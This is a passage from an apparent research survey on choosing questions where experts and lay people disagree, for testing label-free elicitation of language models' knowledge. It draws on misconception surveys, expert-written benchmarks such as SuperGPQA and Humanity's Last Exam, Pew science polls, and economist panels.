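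Two of Graham's surveys, of 2,999 people in total, covered science and the COVID-19 pandemic. When people who had claimed 100 percent certainty about a contested topic were asked again, those who had been right gave their original answer an average probability of 0.93, compared with 0.77 for those who had been wrong. Graham interprets most confident errors as "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot from something misleading that they remember. One Republican was 87 percent sure that Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that a release would have ended the controversy. A year later, that person was 75 percent sure that Obama had released it.

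The result could have arisen because people learned the facts between surveys or gave answers that flattered their party. To check, Graham had some respondents bet on their answers within a single survey. They chose between winning a prize if their answer was right and a fixed chance, such as 8 in 10, of winning the same prize. Those who had claimed to be certain of a falsehood that suited their party bet as if it had about a 78% chance of being true, so neither explanation accounts for much of the result.

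Confident errors on contested topics were no more stable than confident errors on uncontested ones. People who were certain that vaccines cause autism wavered at least as much as people who were certain that lasers work by focusing sound waves. Those who were certain that the planet hadn't warmed were practically guessing. The most stable false belief was that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which many opinion leaders had claimed. People who were confident in this belief still gave it a probability of 0.86 later on. This fits what Pasek and colleagues found about the health-care law, where misperceptions were most common on points that prominent people kept getting wrong. However, the vaccine claim shows that repetition isn't sufficient to make a false belief stable.

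Graham's earliest survey shows a problem with sorting questions by accuracy alone. It asked 1,749 people which of four items the US government spends least on: foreign aid, Medicare, defense or Social Security. Only 28.4 percent correctly chose foreign aid, so K is 5 percent, about what ignorance would produce. But when asked again one to three weeks later, 48.6 percent of the people who got it wrong gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Their stated certainty made almost no difference to this rate. Their answers were therefore not just random guesses, even though few of them can have had a settled view.

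Whether a good test item requires a firmly believed wrong answer is debatable. Luskin and Sood describe a person who knows that Massachusetts is heavily Democratic and infers that a senator from there must be a Democrat. This works for Ed Markey but would have failed a few years earlier for Scott Brown, a Republican. Many people could make that mistake without having believed it beforehand. A language model might make it too, because its training text often associates the state with the party. For testing label-free elicitation, a wrong answer that people commonly infer may therefore be nearly as useful as one they already believe. A firm and widespread belief is still the safer choice, since people are more likely to have written it down.

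### Consequences for choosing questions

Anyone who builds a set of divergent items should publish the percentage of lay people who chose each option, including "don't know", because accuracy alone can't distinguish ignorance from misconception. A useful summary figure is the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option. With four options, this share is about a third if the errors are spread evenly. It was 97 percent on the greenhouse question and 59 percent on the one about the health-care law.

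Respondents should also rate their confidence, ideally as a probability, and at least some of them should answer the same question again a few weeks later. Graham recommends checking every question separately, since some measure false beliefs much better than others. He also tried a training exercise in which people read about four imaginary respondents and learned how confident each one should be. The exercise took most people little more than a minute and raised the correlation between the first and second measurements of false beliefs from 0.15 to 0.21, which still leaves the measurements very noisy.

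The wording also needs care. In true-or-false surveys about conspiracy theories, "true" usually means endorsing the theory, and people tend to agree with survey statements. IGCC's *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, an interview published by a University of California research institute, discusses this weakness. Researchers can reduce the problem by presenting half the myths as true and the other half as false. Luskin and Sood advise particular caution with questions about numbers, because very few people have any precise figure in memory, right or wrong.

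Physics teachers have long used multiple-choice tests whose wrong options come from mistakes that students really make. One such test, the Force Concept Inventory, grew out of extensive qualitative research into how students think. A question about two dropped balls, one twice as heavy as the other, might offer the answer that the heavy one lands in half the time. *Mining Diagnostic Assessment Data for Concept* describes a related approach in which each answer to a question corresponds to a particular type of thinking, and researchers catalogue these types by topic. A set of divergent items could also attach a known misconception to each wrong option.

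The physics education researchers Bao and Redish (2001), in *Concentration analysis*, object that scores alone discard the distribution of wrong answers, and propose measuring how much a class's answers cluster. If a question has a low score and a high concentration, many students chose the same wrong answer, which is the pattern of a misconception gap. Mason, McDermott and colleagues, in *Virtual Tools for Developing SCLAs*, apply the technique to a new test about fluids to see how many different ideas each question brings out.

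*Model analysis* (Bao and Redish, 2006) reports that physics students can hold two incompatible frameworks and switch between them depending on the context. A student may apply Newton's laws to a question about a hockey puck but not to one about a truck. Lay people probably do this with medicine and economics as well, so a question that reveals a misconception in one wording may not in another. It would be sensible to survey people on several differently worded questions for each misconception.

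## Exam questions written by experts that non-experts fail

Physics teachers build their tests around mistakes that students actually make. AI researchers who want expert-level questions usually have specialists write or select exam questions instead, and assume that outsiders won't know the answers. The full process has four steps, but few question sets go through all of them.

1. A specialist writes the question, the correct answer and the wrong options. People without training tend to write questions that are too easy, or to copy wrong answers from poor sources.
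2. Other specialists answer the question without seeing the key. If they disagree, either the question is ambiguous or the key is wrong.
3. Educated outsiders try the question, with plenty of time and a search engine. If they get it right, it takes less expertise than it seemed to.
4. The developers use these results to keep, repair or drop the question. Many also check whether current models can answer it.

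### Forty-eight questions on law, surgery and Lojban

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues documented most of these steps for the 48 two-option questions in *Confirmation bias*, their 2025 study of human supervisors. They suspected that Bowman's participants had done well on MMLU partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. So they chose fields in which most people have no knowledge that a model lacks, and used 12 questions each from contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation.

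The law and surgery questions came from a bar-exam guide and a surgery textbook. The researchers kept the correct option and one wrong one, then changed the phrasing and added irrelevant details so that participants couldn't find the original by searching for it. A detail that looks irrelevant to a layperson, such as the date of a letter, may change the legal position, so domain experts checked that each question still had a clear correct answer and adjusted it where necessary. Finally, the researchers searched for the new versions on Google and confirmed that the originals didn't come up.

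Rewriting questions also helps in a label-free test, even though nobody searches for the answers. If a question and its answer are on the web, both may be in the model's training data, and a method could score well by eliciting the memorised answer. New wording makes this harder, though the model may still match the question to the original case.

For Lojban, one expert wrote the questions and another validated them. One question asks for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differ in only one word, *klaku* (to weep) or *krixa* (to cry out). English uses "cry" for both, so a beginner might well choose the wrong option, and someone who has never seen Lojban can only guess.

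The experts reviewed these questions rather than taking them as an exam. This is a weaker check because a reviewer who knows the intended answer may lean towards it. Similarly, after the study's lay participants saw the model's answer and researched the question online, they became more confident in that answer even when it was wrong.

Finally, the researchers balanced the set of questions. They asked a June 2023 version of GPT-4 each question five times and took its majority answer, then selected questions so that the model was right on nine of the twelve in each field, or 36 of 48 overall. The correct option was A for half of the questions the model got right and half of those it got wrong. Someone who always trusts the model therefore scores 75 percent, and someone who always picks A scores 50 percent. A label-free method that followed the letters rather than the content would also score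 50 percent, so its score would not look like knowledge.

However, the set has only 48 questions, so a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about six percentage points. That is too large to distinguish methods that differ by only a few points. The balance also holds only for that version of GPT-4, so researchers using another model would have to select the questions again.

### What outsiders manage with and without a search engine

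In the same paper, 192 people without help each answered four questions from a larger pool of similar material. They got 55 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. After correcting for guessing, an estimated 10 percent knew the answer.

Ten other people answered the 48 questions using web search but no AI, spending roughly 20 minutes on each. They averaged 73 percent, close to GPT-4's 75. The two groups had different questions, and the Lojban items in the larger pool only asked which of two sentences was grammatical, so the difference in their scores only roughly measures what searching adds. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50 and 58.

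Questions that non-experts can answer by searching are a problem in sandwiching, because the lay supervisors could find the answers without the model, but they can be useful in a label-free test. If someone with no training can piece the answer together from web pages in 20 minutes, the model has probably read those pages, so a failure is more likely to be due to the elicitation method.

Lay baselines also depend on who counts as lay. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, say that MMLU's 14,042 test questions came from free online sources and that people without expertise score close to chance on them. MMLU's creators reported that crowd workers scored about 35 percent, which implies that 13 percent knew the answer. Bowman's participants scored 57 percent unaided, which implies that 43 percent knew it. Of Recchia's 116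 participants in the 48-question study, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine, and 10 in law.

### SuperGPQA

*SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) contains 26,529 questions across 285 graduate disciplines, with at least 50 in each. A set this large needed a division of labour. Experts, meaning people who had or were pursuing a PhD, chose the source material, preferably worked examples from textbooks. Students at leading Chinese universities then translated the questions where necessary, made them multiple-choice and added wrong options, for an average of 9.67 options per question.

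At first the students also looked for sources, but the experts found the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, which wasted much of the early budget. Exercise websites caused more trouble because even some of the experts trusted their answers, and correcting the errors later took a lot of time and money. Du and colleagues also noticed that several leading models often repeated the websites' mistakes and faulty reasoning, which suggests that the models had learned them there.

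They turned this into a screening rule. If several models choose the same wrong option, the question is suspect, and an expert solves it again with unrestricted web access. Experts said they spent more than half an hour on each of these questions. The rule about web access comes from GPQA, an earlier set of 448 graduate-level questions described in its title as "Google-proof".

Models can share an error that they learned from exercise websites. Such an error can mislead a label-free elicitation method in the same way as the myth about blue blood, because the model has seen it in training and predicts it easily. A survey would not reveal the error, since the public has never heard of the problem. When an expert has confirmed the answer key and the models still agree on a different answer, the question is one of the most useful in the set for testing whether a method can overcome a false answer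 from the training text.

The process has no step in which non-experts attempt the questions, so it is an assumption, though a fairly safe one, that they would fail. About 42 percent of the questions require calculation, and 77 percent are in science, engineering or medicine. Economics has 873 questions and sociology 143, together about 4 percent of the set, so few questions come from the fields in which ordinary people are most likely to have opinions.

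Longer lists of options also make the measured gap bigger. If every expert is right and every layperson guesses at random among m options, the lay–expert gap is 1 − 1/m. That is 50 points with two options, 75 with four and about 90 with SuperGPQA's average number of options, although the public knows equally little in each case.

### Humanity's Last Exam and filtering against models

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had models screen questions before any expert reviewed them. According to the version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed. The prizes were $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Each question had to be original and hard to look up, with one unambiguous answer and a written solution.

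Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. Organisers and experts approved the final 2,500 public questions, as well as a private set for detecting models that had been trained on the public one. About a quarter of the public questions are multiple-choice.

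This kind of filtering makes a test look harder than it is. Suppose a model gets a certain type of question right half the time. On a single attempt it will miss half of those questions, which then stay on the test, but it will get about half of them right when it tries again. Partly for this reason, the models of the time scored a little above zero on the finished exam (GPT-4o got 2.7 percent), and the developers warn against reading much into small gains at that level.

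The best questions for label-free elicitation are those that a model could answer but doesn't when simply asked. The filter keeps these, but it also keeps questions whose answers the model never learned and questions with a wrong answer key. If a label-free method scores 5 percent on what remains, it is hard to tell why. Recchia's team avoided some of this difficulty by keeping both successes and failures in fixed proportions. Steyvers and colleagues selected 350 MMLU questions for each model without using the answer key, spreading them roughly evenly from low to high model confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55 percent of its questions right.

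A model that scores below chance on multiple-choice questions may favor a particular wrong option, as a negative K suggests people do. The rule for these questions may therefore select some that have a false answer models tend to choose. Others will have passed by luck. If five models each guessed once among five options, the chance that all would be wrong is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

### Mostly ignorance gaps

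On nearly all questions of this kind, experts and the public differ because the public doesn't know the answer. The professors or students who write the wrong options want to mislead someone who half knows the subject. They have no reason to consult popular belief, and no popular belief exists on a question about Lojban or the symmetries of a pericyclic reaction.

Recchia's data on unaided participants support this. When people said they were doing more than guessing, they were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent overall. If misconceptions were common, people with some confidence in their answers should have done worse than chance. These are averages, though, so individual questions could be exceptions. For instance, many people may believe that a spoken agreement is never binding, and a contract-law question could easily include that as an option.

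### When models match the experts

Leading models now score above 90 percent on MMLU, about the expert level. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation (scores bunched near the top) in almost half of 60 widely used benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 25.3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. A press summary from February 2026, *The AI Benchmark That Stumps Every Model* (2026), put the best models just under 50 percent, and developers have released stronger ones since.

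If a model already gives the expert answer when asked directly, a label-free method has nothing to recover. Researchers can still use the questions with a weaker model or a base model. On SuperGPQA, the base version of DeepSeek-V3 answered 32 percent of the questions correctly, and the fine-tuned version answered 47 percent. Some of that difference probably comes from knowledge that the base model had but didn't show, though fine-tuning may also have taught it new things.

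Another option is to change the question format. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote questions from SuperGPQA, GPQA, MMLU and three other sets as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank items and open questions. Models often got a question right in one format and wrong in another. One nine-billion-parameter model answered only 12 percent of the questions correctly in all four formats, including the original multiple choice.

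Internal coherence maximization labels individual statements true or false, so a good multiple-choice score doesn't guarantee that a model will do well with it. Some exam questions also can't be converted into true-or-false statements. For example, "Which of these is the best treatment?" has no fixed answer without the alternatives. Liu and colleagues had four models screen the questions for such problems and kept only those that at least three approved. After further checks on the rewriting, 11,842 questions remained.

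Correct answers can also be informative if the model shows its working. In the saturation study, a judge model compared pairs of correct solutions by different models, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well each model would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about five times smaller than when they assumed that every new model was as good as the average earlier one. However, judges from late 2024 underestimated the ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025. The technique is also a poor fit for the label-free methods described here, since most of them produce only a one-word label for each statement, with no working to compare.

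## Surveys of scientists and the public, and public-knowledge quizzes

Exam questions seldom cover subjects on which the public has an opinion. Pollsters choose subjects that people already argue about, and occasionally they ask scientists the same questions. The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015). Interviewers telephoned 2,002 American adults in August 2014, and 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, answered online in September and October.

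Both groups answered 13 of the same questions. The table gives the percentage of each group that took the position in the first column. The last column shows whether the question is a divergent item.

| Position | Scientists | Public | Gap | Different top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified (GM) food is safe to eat | 88 | 37 | 51 | Yes |
| Favour using animals in research | 89 | 47 | 42 | Yes, narrowly |
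| Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 68 | 28 | 40 | Yes |
| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87 | 50 | 37 | No |
| Humans have evolved over time | 98 | 65 | 33 | No |
| Growing world population will be a major problem | 82 | 59 | 23 | No |
| Favour more offshore oil drilling | 32 | 52 | 20 | Yes |
| Favour more nuclear power plants | 65 | 45 | 20 | Yes |
| Childhood vaccines should be compulsory | 86 | 68 | 18 | No |
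| Astronauts are essential to the US space program | 47 | 59 | 12 | Yes |
| Favour more use of bioengineered fuel | 78 | 68 | 10 | No |
| Favour more fracking | 31 | 39 | 8 | No |
| The space station was a good investment | 68 | 64 | 4 | No |

Four of the questions, two on food safety and one each on climate and evolution, ask about facts, but only the food questions are divergent items. On climate, the half of the public that disagreed with the scientists split between natural causes (23 percent) and no solid evidence of warming (25 percent), so the expert answer was the most popular by a wide margin. A method that copied the public's most common answer would get both climate and evolution right, despite gaps of more than 30 points between scientists and the public.

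The other nine questions ask for a preference, a policy or a forecast, and most of them have no expert answer key. A biologist knows more than most people about what animal experiments achieve, but that doesn't settle how much suffering the results are worth. Having a stake may also affect the answer. Among AAAS members, 96 percent of those who had recently done animal research favoured it, compared with 86 percent of the rest. Researchers could make some of these questions usable by asking about a fact that bears on the policy, such as whether vaccines cause autism instead of whether the state should require them.

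### Scientists from every field

According to Rainie and Funk (2015), in *About the Survey*, AAAS membership is open to everyone, and 18.8 percent of the 19,984 members who received an invitation completed the survey. Half of those who replied worked in biomedical fields, 8 percent in physics or astronomy, and 9 percent in social science, history or policy, and a physicist's opinion of a GM crop counted as much as a geneticist's.

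The choice of experts matters more on some questions than on others. Pew Research Center's *An Elaboration of AAAS Scientists’ Views* (2015) breaks the answers down by field. Among biomedical scientists with a doctorate and a full-time job, 92 percent said GM food was safe, close to the 88 percent for the whole sample. Among chemists with a doctorate and a full-time job, 81 percent said food grown with pesticides was safe, compared with 70 percent of biomedical scientists. Using the chemists as the experts would widen the gap with the public on pesticides from 40 points to 53. On fracking, where values matter more, 53 percent of engineers were in favour, compared with 25 percent of members in biomedical fields.

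Toxicologists are better placed than chemists or biomedical scientists to judge pesticide residues, but the published breakdown doesn't list them separately. Pew warns that members of a relevant discipline may have no expertise in the particular topic. Defining experts more narrowly can make a large difference. Pew cites a survey from about 2008 in which 82 percent of Earth scientists, but 98 percent of those with the most direct expertise in climate, said that human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures.

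A formal assessment of the evidence, where one exists, makes a better answer key than a poll of experts. Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) cites a 2016 report by the US National Academies, which described a consensus among American experts that GM food is safe, and a Japanese expert panel that reached the same conclusion in 2019. Test builders who used such assessments would need survey data only for the public's views.

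### What has changed since 2014

The newer surveys covered only the public, so the scientists' figures still date from 2014. The public's views on evolution seem to have changed the most. Branch's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds* reports that eight in ten Americans accepted human evolution in Pew's 2023–24 survey of 36,908 adults. That would cut the gap from 33 points to 18.

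Nearly all of this change comes from the wording. In 2014, respondents first chose between "evolved" and "always existed in their present form", and only those who chose evolution could then say that God had guided it. The newer survey offered evolution without God, evolution guided by God, and no evolution in a single question. Scientific American's *How many creationists are there in America* describes an experiment in which Pew randomly assigned people to one format or the other. In the two-step format, 68 percent said that humans had evolved, close to the 65 percent in 2014. In the single-question format, 81 percent did, close to the 80 percent in the newer survey. In Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism*, 37 percent chose the statement that God created humans in their present form within the past 10,000 years, more than twice the 17 percent who rejected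 evolution in Pew's survey.

The share of Americans who say that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity has hardly changed since 2016. It was 48 percent in March 2026 and has ranged from 45 to 53 percent over that period, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026). The share who see no solid evidence of warming was 12 percent, half the 2014 figure, but 17 percent were unsure. An April 2026 poll asked people to assume that global warming is happening and say what causes it, and 59 percent said mostly human activities, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026).

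The public's view that GM food is unsafe looks less solid than it did in 2014, when 57 percent of Americans held it. Pew's 2019–20 survey let people say that they didn't know enough to judge. Conrow gives the American results as 38 percent unsafe, 27 percent safe and 33 percent who didn't know enough. Of the people who gave a view, 58 percent said unsafe, compared with 61 percent in 2014, so the balance of opinion is about the same. But a third of the public now says it doesn't know enough, and the 2014 survey, which offered only two options, had pushed people like them to choose one.

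Pew has also asked whether GM food is worse for health than other food. In its 2018 survey, 49 percent said it was, as did 51 percent in the 2019 survey reported in Pew Research Center (2020). In 2024, the advocacy group Research!America found that 37 percent said so and 47 percent chose "neither better nor worse" (*When it comes to your health, do you feel genetically modified foods*). If public opinion did shift, this version of the question is no longer a divergent item, but the 14-point drop could also come from the change in pollster and sample.

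### Quizzes with known answers

A quiz avoids the trouble with polling scientists, because its writers choose questions that already have settled answers. The oldest American series belongs to the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. The Board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts* (2020) reports that adults got 59 percent of the basic questions right in 1992 and 62 percent in 2018. Most of the items are true-or-false, so if everyone who didn't know an answer had guessed, only about a quarter of the public would have known the typical answer.

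A score below chance is poor evidence of misconceptions, because the board counts "don't know" as a wrong answer. People who admit ignorance therefore score lower, on average, than people who guess. Adults without a high school diploma, for example, got 41 percent right in 2018, compared with 73 percent for those with a bachelor's degree (the board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts, by respondent characteristic*, 2020).

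Two quiz items have similar scores, probably for different reasons. Roughly half of Americans correctly reject the statement that lasers work by focusing sound waves, and roughly half correctly reject the statement that antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria. The laser score seems to reflect ignorance, since hardly anybody writes that lasers focus sound, and even confident belief in the false answer was unstable in Graham's surveys. But plenty of people take antibiotics for a cold or advise others to. The antibiotics item is therefore the better candidate for testing resistance to popular error, though a survey with confidence ratings would have to confirm this.

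Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that Hans Rosling co-founded, quizzes people about world development. Rosling's book *Factfulness* (2018) gives results from about 12,000 people in 14 countries, who answered 12 questions with three options each. Guessing would produce four right answers on average, and people averaged about two. One question asked whether the share of the world's population in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed about the same or almost halved over the previous 20 years. The right answer was that it had almost halved, which 7 percent of people chose. The formula for guessing gives a K of about minus 40 percent for this question, far lower than for any of the survey questions above.

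People clearly err systematically on the poverty question, but they may never have held a specific false belief about poverty rates. Rosling blames a general sense that the world is getting worse, which people apply to whatever they are asked. On his account, the error is an inference, like the one about the senator from Massachusetts. The question would still be useful in a test, because language models have probably read enough news stories about famine and war to make the same inference.

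The set is flawed as a test of label-free methods because the right answer to most of the 12 questions is also the most hopeful one. A method that only sorted statements into cheerful and gloomy ones would score very well if it happened to mark the cheerful ones true, and close to zero if it marked them false. Neither score would reveal much about what the model knows. Adding questions on which the gloomy answer is right, such as ones about falling wildlife populations, would help. The answers also go out of date as the world changes, so each item needs a year.

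### Answers that express allegiance

Rosling's respondents presumably did not know what development economists think, but people who give the wrong answer on evolution often do know what biologists think. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 47 percent of those who said that humans had always existed in their present form also said that scientists generally agree that humans evolved.

The National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* describes a 2012 experiment that shows the effect of wording. When asked whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals, 48 percent of respondents said it was true. When the statement began "according to the theory of evolution", 72 percent said it was true. A similar mention of astronomers raised the share who answered "true" to a statement about the Big Bang from 39 to 60 percent.

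The people who make up that 24-point difference on evolution may understand the theory and sincerely reject it, or they may hear the plain question as asking which side they are on. A researcher quoted in Christianity Today argues for the second explanation, saying that people who answer such questions are "signaling more about their own moral position and group identity". Pew's experiment with the two formats also supports this explanation. In the two-step version, 59 percent of black Protestants said that humans had always existed in their present form, compared with 27 percent when they could immediately say that God had guided evolution. People with no religious affiliation to reconcile with evolution gave nearly identical answers in both versions.

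The single question also makes evolution an item on which experts and the public differ, but not a usable one. The most common answer in 2023–24, chosen by 47 percent, was that God guided or allowed evolution, while 90 percent of AAAS members had attributed it to natural processes. The two groups now differ on whether God had a role, which biology can't establish, so there is no expert answer key for that part of the question.

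On climate change, more educated Democrats are more likely to share the scientists' view, but more educated Republicans are not. Among Democrats, 63 percent of those with no more than a high school diploma blame human activity, compared with 90 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, the figure is about 20 percent at every level of education. Republicans with postgraduate degrees are more likely than the least educated Republicans to blame natural patterns, by 48 percent to 29. If ignorance were the whole explanation for the disagreement, more schooling should move both parties towards the scientists' view.

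The answers may still be sincere. Educated Republicans may have read more arguments against the scientific view and believed them. Graham's betting experiment also suggests that only a small share of confident wrong answers are deliberate misreports.

For a label-free test, it may not matter much whether people believe what they write, because a base model learns from the text either way. Allegiance causes a different problem, because the answers on evolution and climate go along with a recognisable political or religious voice. A method could mark statements true according to which side would say them, as most methods did with the PolitiFact statements in the experiments by Canavan and colleagues. On these two questions, it might score perfectly by marking true whatever the people who agree with the scientists would say.

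Rewording the items to begin "according to scientists" would not solve the problem, because the prompt would then specify whose opinion to report. A high score would show only that the model can report what scientists think, but the test is meant to measure whether a method arrives at that answer without being directed to it.

### Turning a survey question into a test item

The GM food question is the strongest of Pew's 13, since it is factual, divergent and backed by a formal assessment. A method such as internal coherence maximization needs statements to label true or false, so the two answers to the question become a pair:

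| Statement | Expert label | Lay label |
|---|---|---|
| It is generally safe to eat genetically modified foods. | True | False |
| It is generally unsafe to eat genetically modified foods. | False | True |

The method's consistency rule prevents both statements from getting the same label. If the method labels the first one true, its answer on this item matches the experts' view, and otherwise it matches the public's.

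Converting the survey percentages to labels discards a good deal of information. The public split 57 to 37 percent in the 2014 survey, but a 51 to 49 split would have produced the same lay label. The table omits the third of Americans who later said they didn't know enough. A test builder can keep these figures with the item and report scores separately for large and small majorities. The pair also counts as only one observation, because the rule determines the second label once the method has assigned the first.

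In 2014, 67 percent of the public said that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. Someone who calls GM food "unsafe" may mean that nobody has ruled out harm, while a toxicologist may take the word to mean that there is evidence of harm. Part of the disagreement in the survey could therefore be about how much proof safety requires, but a true-or-false label treats all of it as a factual error.

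Questions with more than two answers lose more information when reduced to a single true-or-false statement. If the climate question becomes "The Earth is warming mostly because of human activity", the label "False" groups people who blame natural patterns with people who deny that the Earth is warming, although these beliefs contradict each other. Writing one statement per answer keeps them separate, and a rule can then require that only one statement is true.

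Test builders could also ask a model how most people would answer each question. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people whether they agreed with various statements and whether most other people would, then put both questions to 35 language models. On average, a model's two answers differed on only about a tenth of the statements, mostly aphorisms. If a model labels GM food safe and also predicts that most people would call it safe, its prediction is wrong, and its label doesn't show that it can depart from the popular answer. Test builders could set such items aside.

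Researchers could also replace the broad question with narrower ones. The Extension Foundation describes a study by Hasell and Stroud (2020), which used survey responses to true-or-false statements such as "Eating GMOs changes a person's genetic makeup". Biologists would agree that this statement is false, and it is already in true-or-false form. But the 51-point gap was measured on the question about safety, so the gap on the narrower statement would need its own survey.

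## Economist panels set against public opinion

Pew's figures for scientists date from 2014, but economists answer such questions regularly. Since about the end of 2010, the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business has been asking a panel of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about the economy. Older papers call it the IGM panel, after the school's Initiative on Global Markets. The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets now runs it, and Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* lists two sister panels, one for Europe and one for finance.

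### How the panel votes

The US panel has 41 members, six of them women, with an average age of 61, according to the Economics Observatory, a British website about economic research. They all work at a few elite American departments. The organisers chose them to include Democrats, Republicans and independents.

About twice a month, panel members receive a few statements by email. They answer "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree", "strongly disagree" or "no opinion", and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The center publishes each answer under the economist's name. To judge whether there is a consensus, people usually add together the two "agree" shares or the two "disagree" shares.

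The result of comparing economists with the public depends on which of the Clark Center's two charts is used. The center's *Methodology* explains that the plain chart includes panel members who didn't answer in the total, while the weighted chart leaves them out and weights each vote by confidence. Suppose 24 of 40 members agree with confidence 8, eight are uncertain with confidence 4, and eight don't reply. The plain chart shows 60 percent agreeing (24/40), and the weighted chart shows 86 percent (192/224).

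This probably explains why two accounts of a 2012 poll differ. The poll asked whether local limits on rent increases had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. PolicyEd's *Knowledge Base* reports that 95 percent disagreed, while participants in a German study described below were told "more than 80%".

Economists dispute whether party politics influences the votes. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) found broad consensus, especially on questions with a large literature, and no split into liberal and conservative camps. The economist Bryan Caplan complains in *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* (Bet On It) that the answers on President Obama's 2009 stimulus package are what one would expect from a group of non-experts with two Democrats for every Republican. This dispute is a reason to prefer statements on which economists from both parties agree,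 or ones that no party has taken up.

### Nineteen questions for economists and households

Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, asked the public 19 of the panel's questions in telephone surveys of about 1,000 households each, between December 2011 and December 2012. (Zingales directed the initiative behind the panel and was a panel member.) The share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the share of the public who did by 35 percentage points on average. The table shows nine of the questions, in percent.

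| Statement, shortened | Economists agreeing | Economists uncertain or without opinion | Public agreeing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon or gasoline tax cuts CO2 more cheaply than car standards | 93 | 5 | 23 | 70 |
| The US can afford Medicare and Medicaid without cuts or taxes on incomes below $250,000 | 0 | 15 | 68 | 68 |
| "Buy American" rules significantly raise manufacturing employment | 11 | 31 | 76 | 64 |
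| The NAFTA trade agreement made US citizens better off on average | 95 | 5 | 46 | 48 |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 92 | 3 | 46 | 46 |
| Very few investors can consistently predict a stock's daily moves | 100 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| The typical chief executive is paid more than they add to the firm's value | 39 | 52 | 67 | 27 |
| The benefits of the 2009 stimulus exceed its costs | 53 | 33 | 43 | 9 |
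| School vouchers would make most students better off | 51 | 43 | 56 | 5 |

Politics explains little of the gap between the economists and the public. The economists were more liberal and trusted markets and government more, but when Sapienza and Zingales compared them only with Democrats who had at least moderate trust in markets, the average gap was still 30 points.

The gap between economists and the public was largest where economists agreed with one another most. It was about four percentage points smaller for every ten-point increase in the share of economists who were uncertain or had no opinion. With 19 questions, this result was significant only at the 10 percent level, but it became stronger after controlling for how partisan each question was.

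Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. On all but two questions, between 36 and 68 percent of the public agreed. If the public splits evenly and economists are unanimous, the gap is 50 points whichever side the economists take. The stock-price question has a gap of 45 points, but most people gave the economists' answer, so it isn't a question on which the two groups disagree. The question about chief executives has a gap of 27 points, but more than half of the economists were unsure, so it has no expert answer to score against.

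### Why the public disagrees

Sapienza and Zingales tested whether people would change their answers when told what experts think. In a separate wave of the survey, interviewers introduced three of the statements with "Nearly all economic experts agree that". Support for the carbon-tax statement rose only from 22.5 to 25.7 percent, and support for the NAFTA statement from 46.2 to 51.4 percent. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55.2 to 42.7 percent. With samples of this size, chance could explain a three-point change but is unlikely to explain a fall of more than twelve points.

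The researchers conclude that a lack of information doesn't explain the gap. Most respondents knew that car standards cost money too, since 70 percent expected them to raise car prices. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people distrust assumptions that economists take for granted. An economist who calls a carbon tax cheaper is likely to assume that the government will return the revenue fairly. Only 17 percent of people who preferred car standards said they would change their minds if the government promised to cut other taxes in compensation. Of the rest, 51 percent said they didn't trust the government to do it, and 14 percent said they didn't trust experts. Trust in government also predicted the public's support for the carbon tax, but not the economists'.

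Economists and the public may also interpret the same statement differently. Ninety-two percent of the economists agreed that the stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53 percent thought its benefits exceeded its costs. Taken literally, the claim about unemployment is true if the package created a single job. Among the public, the figures were 46 and 43 percent, perhaps because people took both statements to be about whether the stimulus was worth it. On NAFTA, economists add up gains and losses across the country, whereas some people think of their own situation. A fifth of those who said the agreement had hurt the average citizen explained that they were personally worse off. Panel members also answer publicly and have reputations to protect, which may push them towards the textbook answer.

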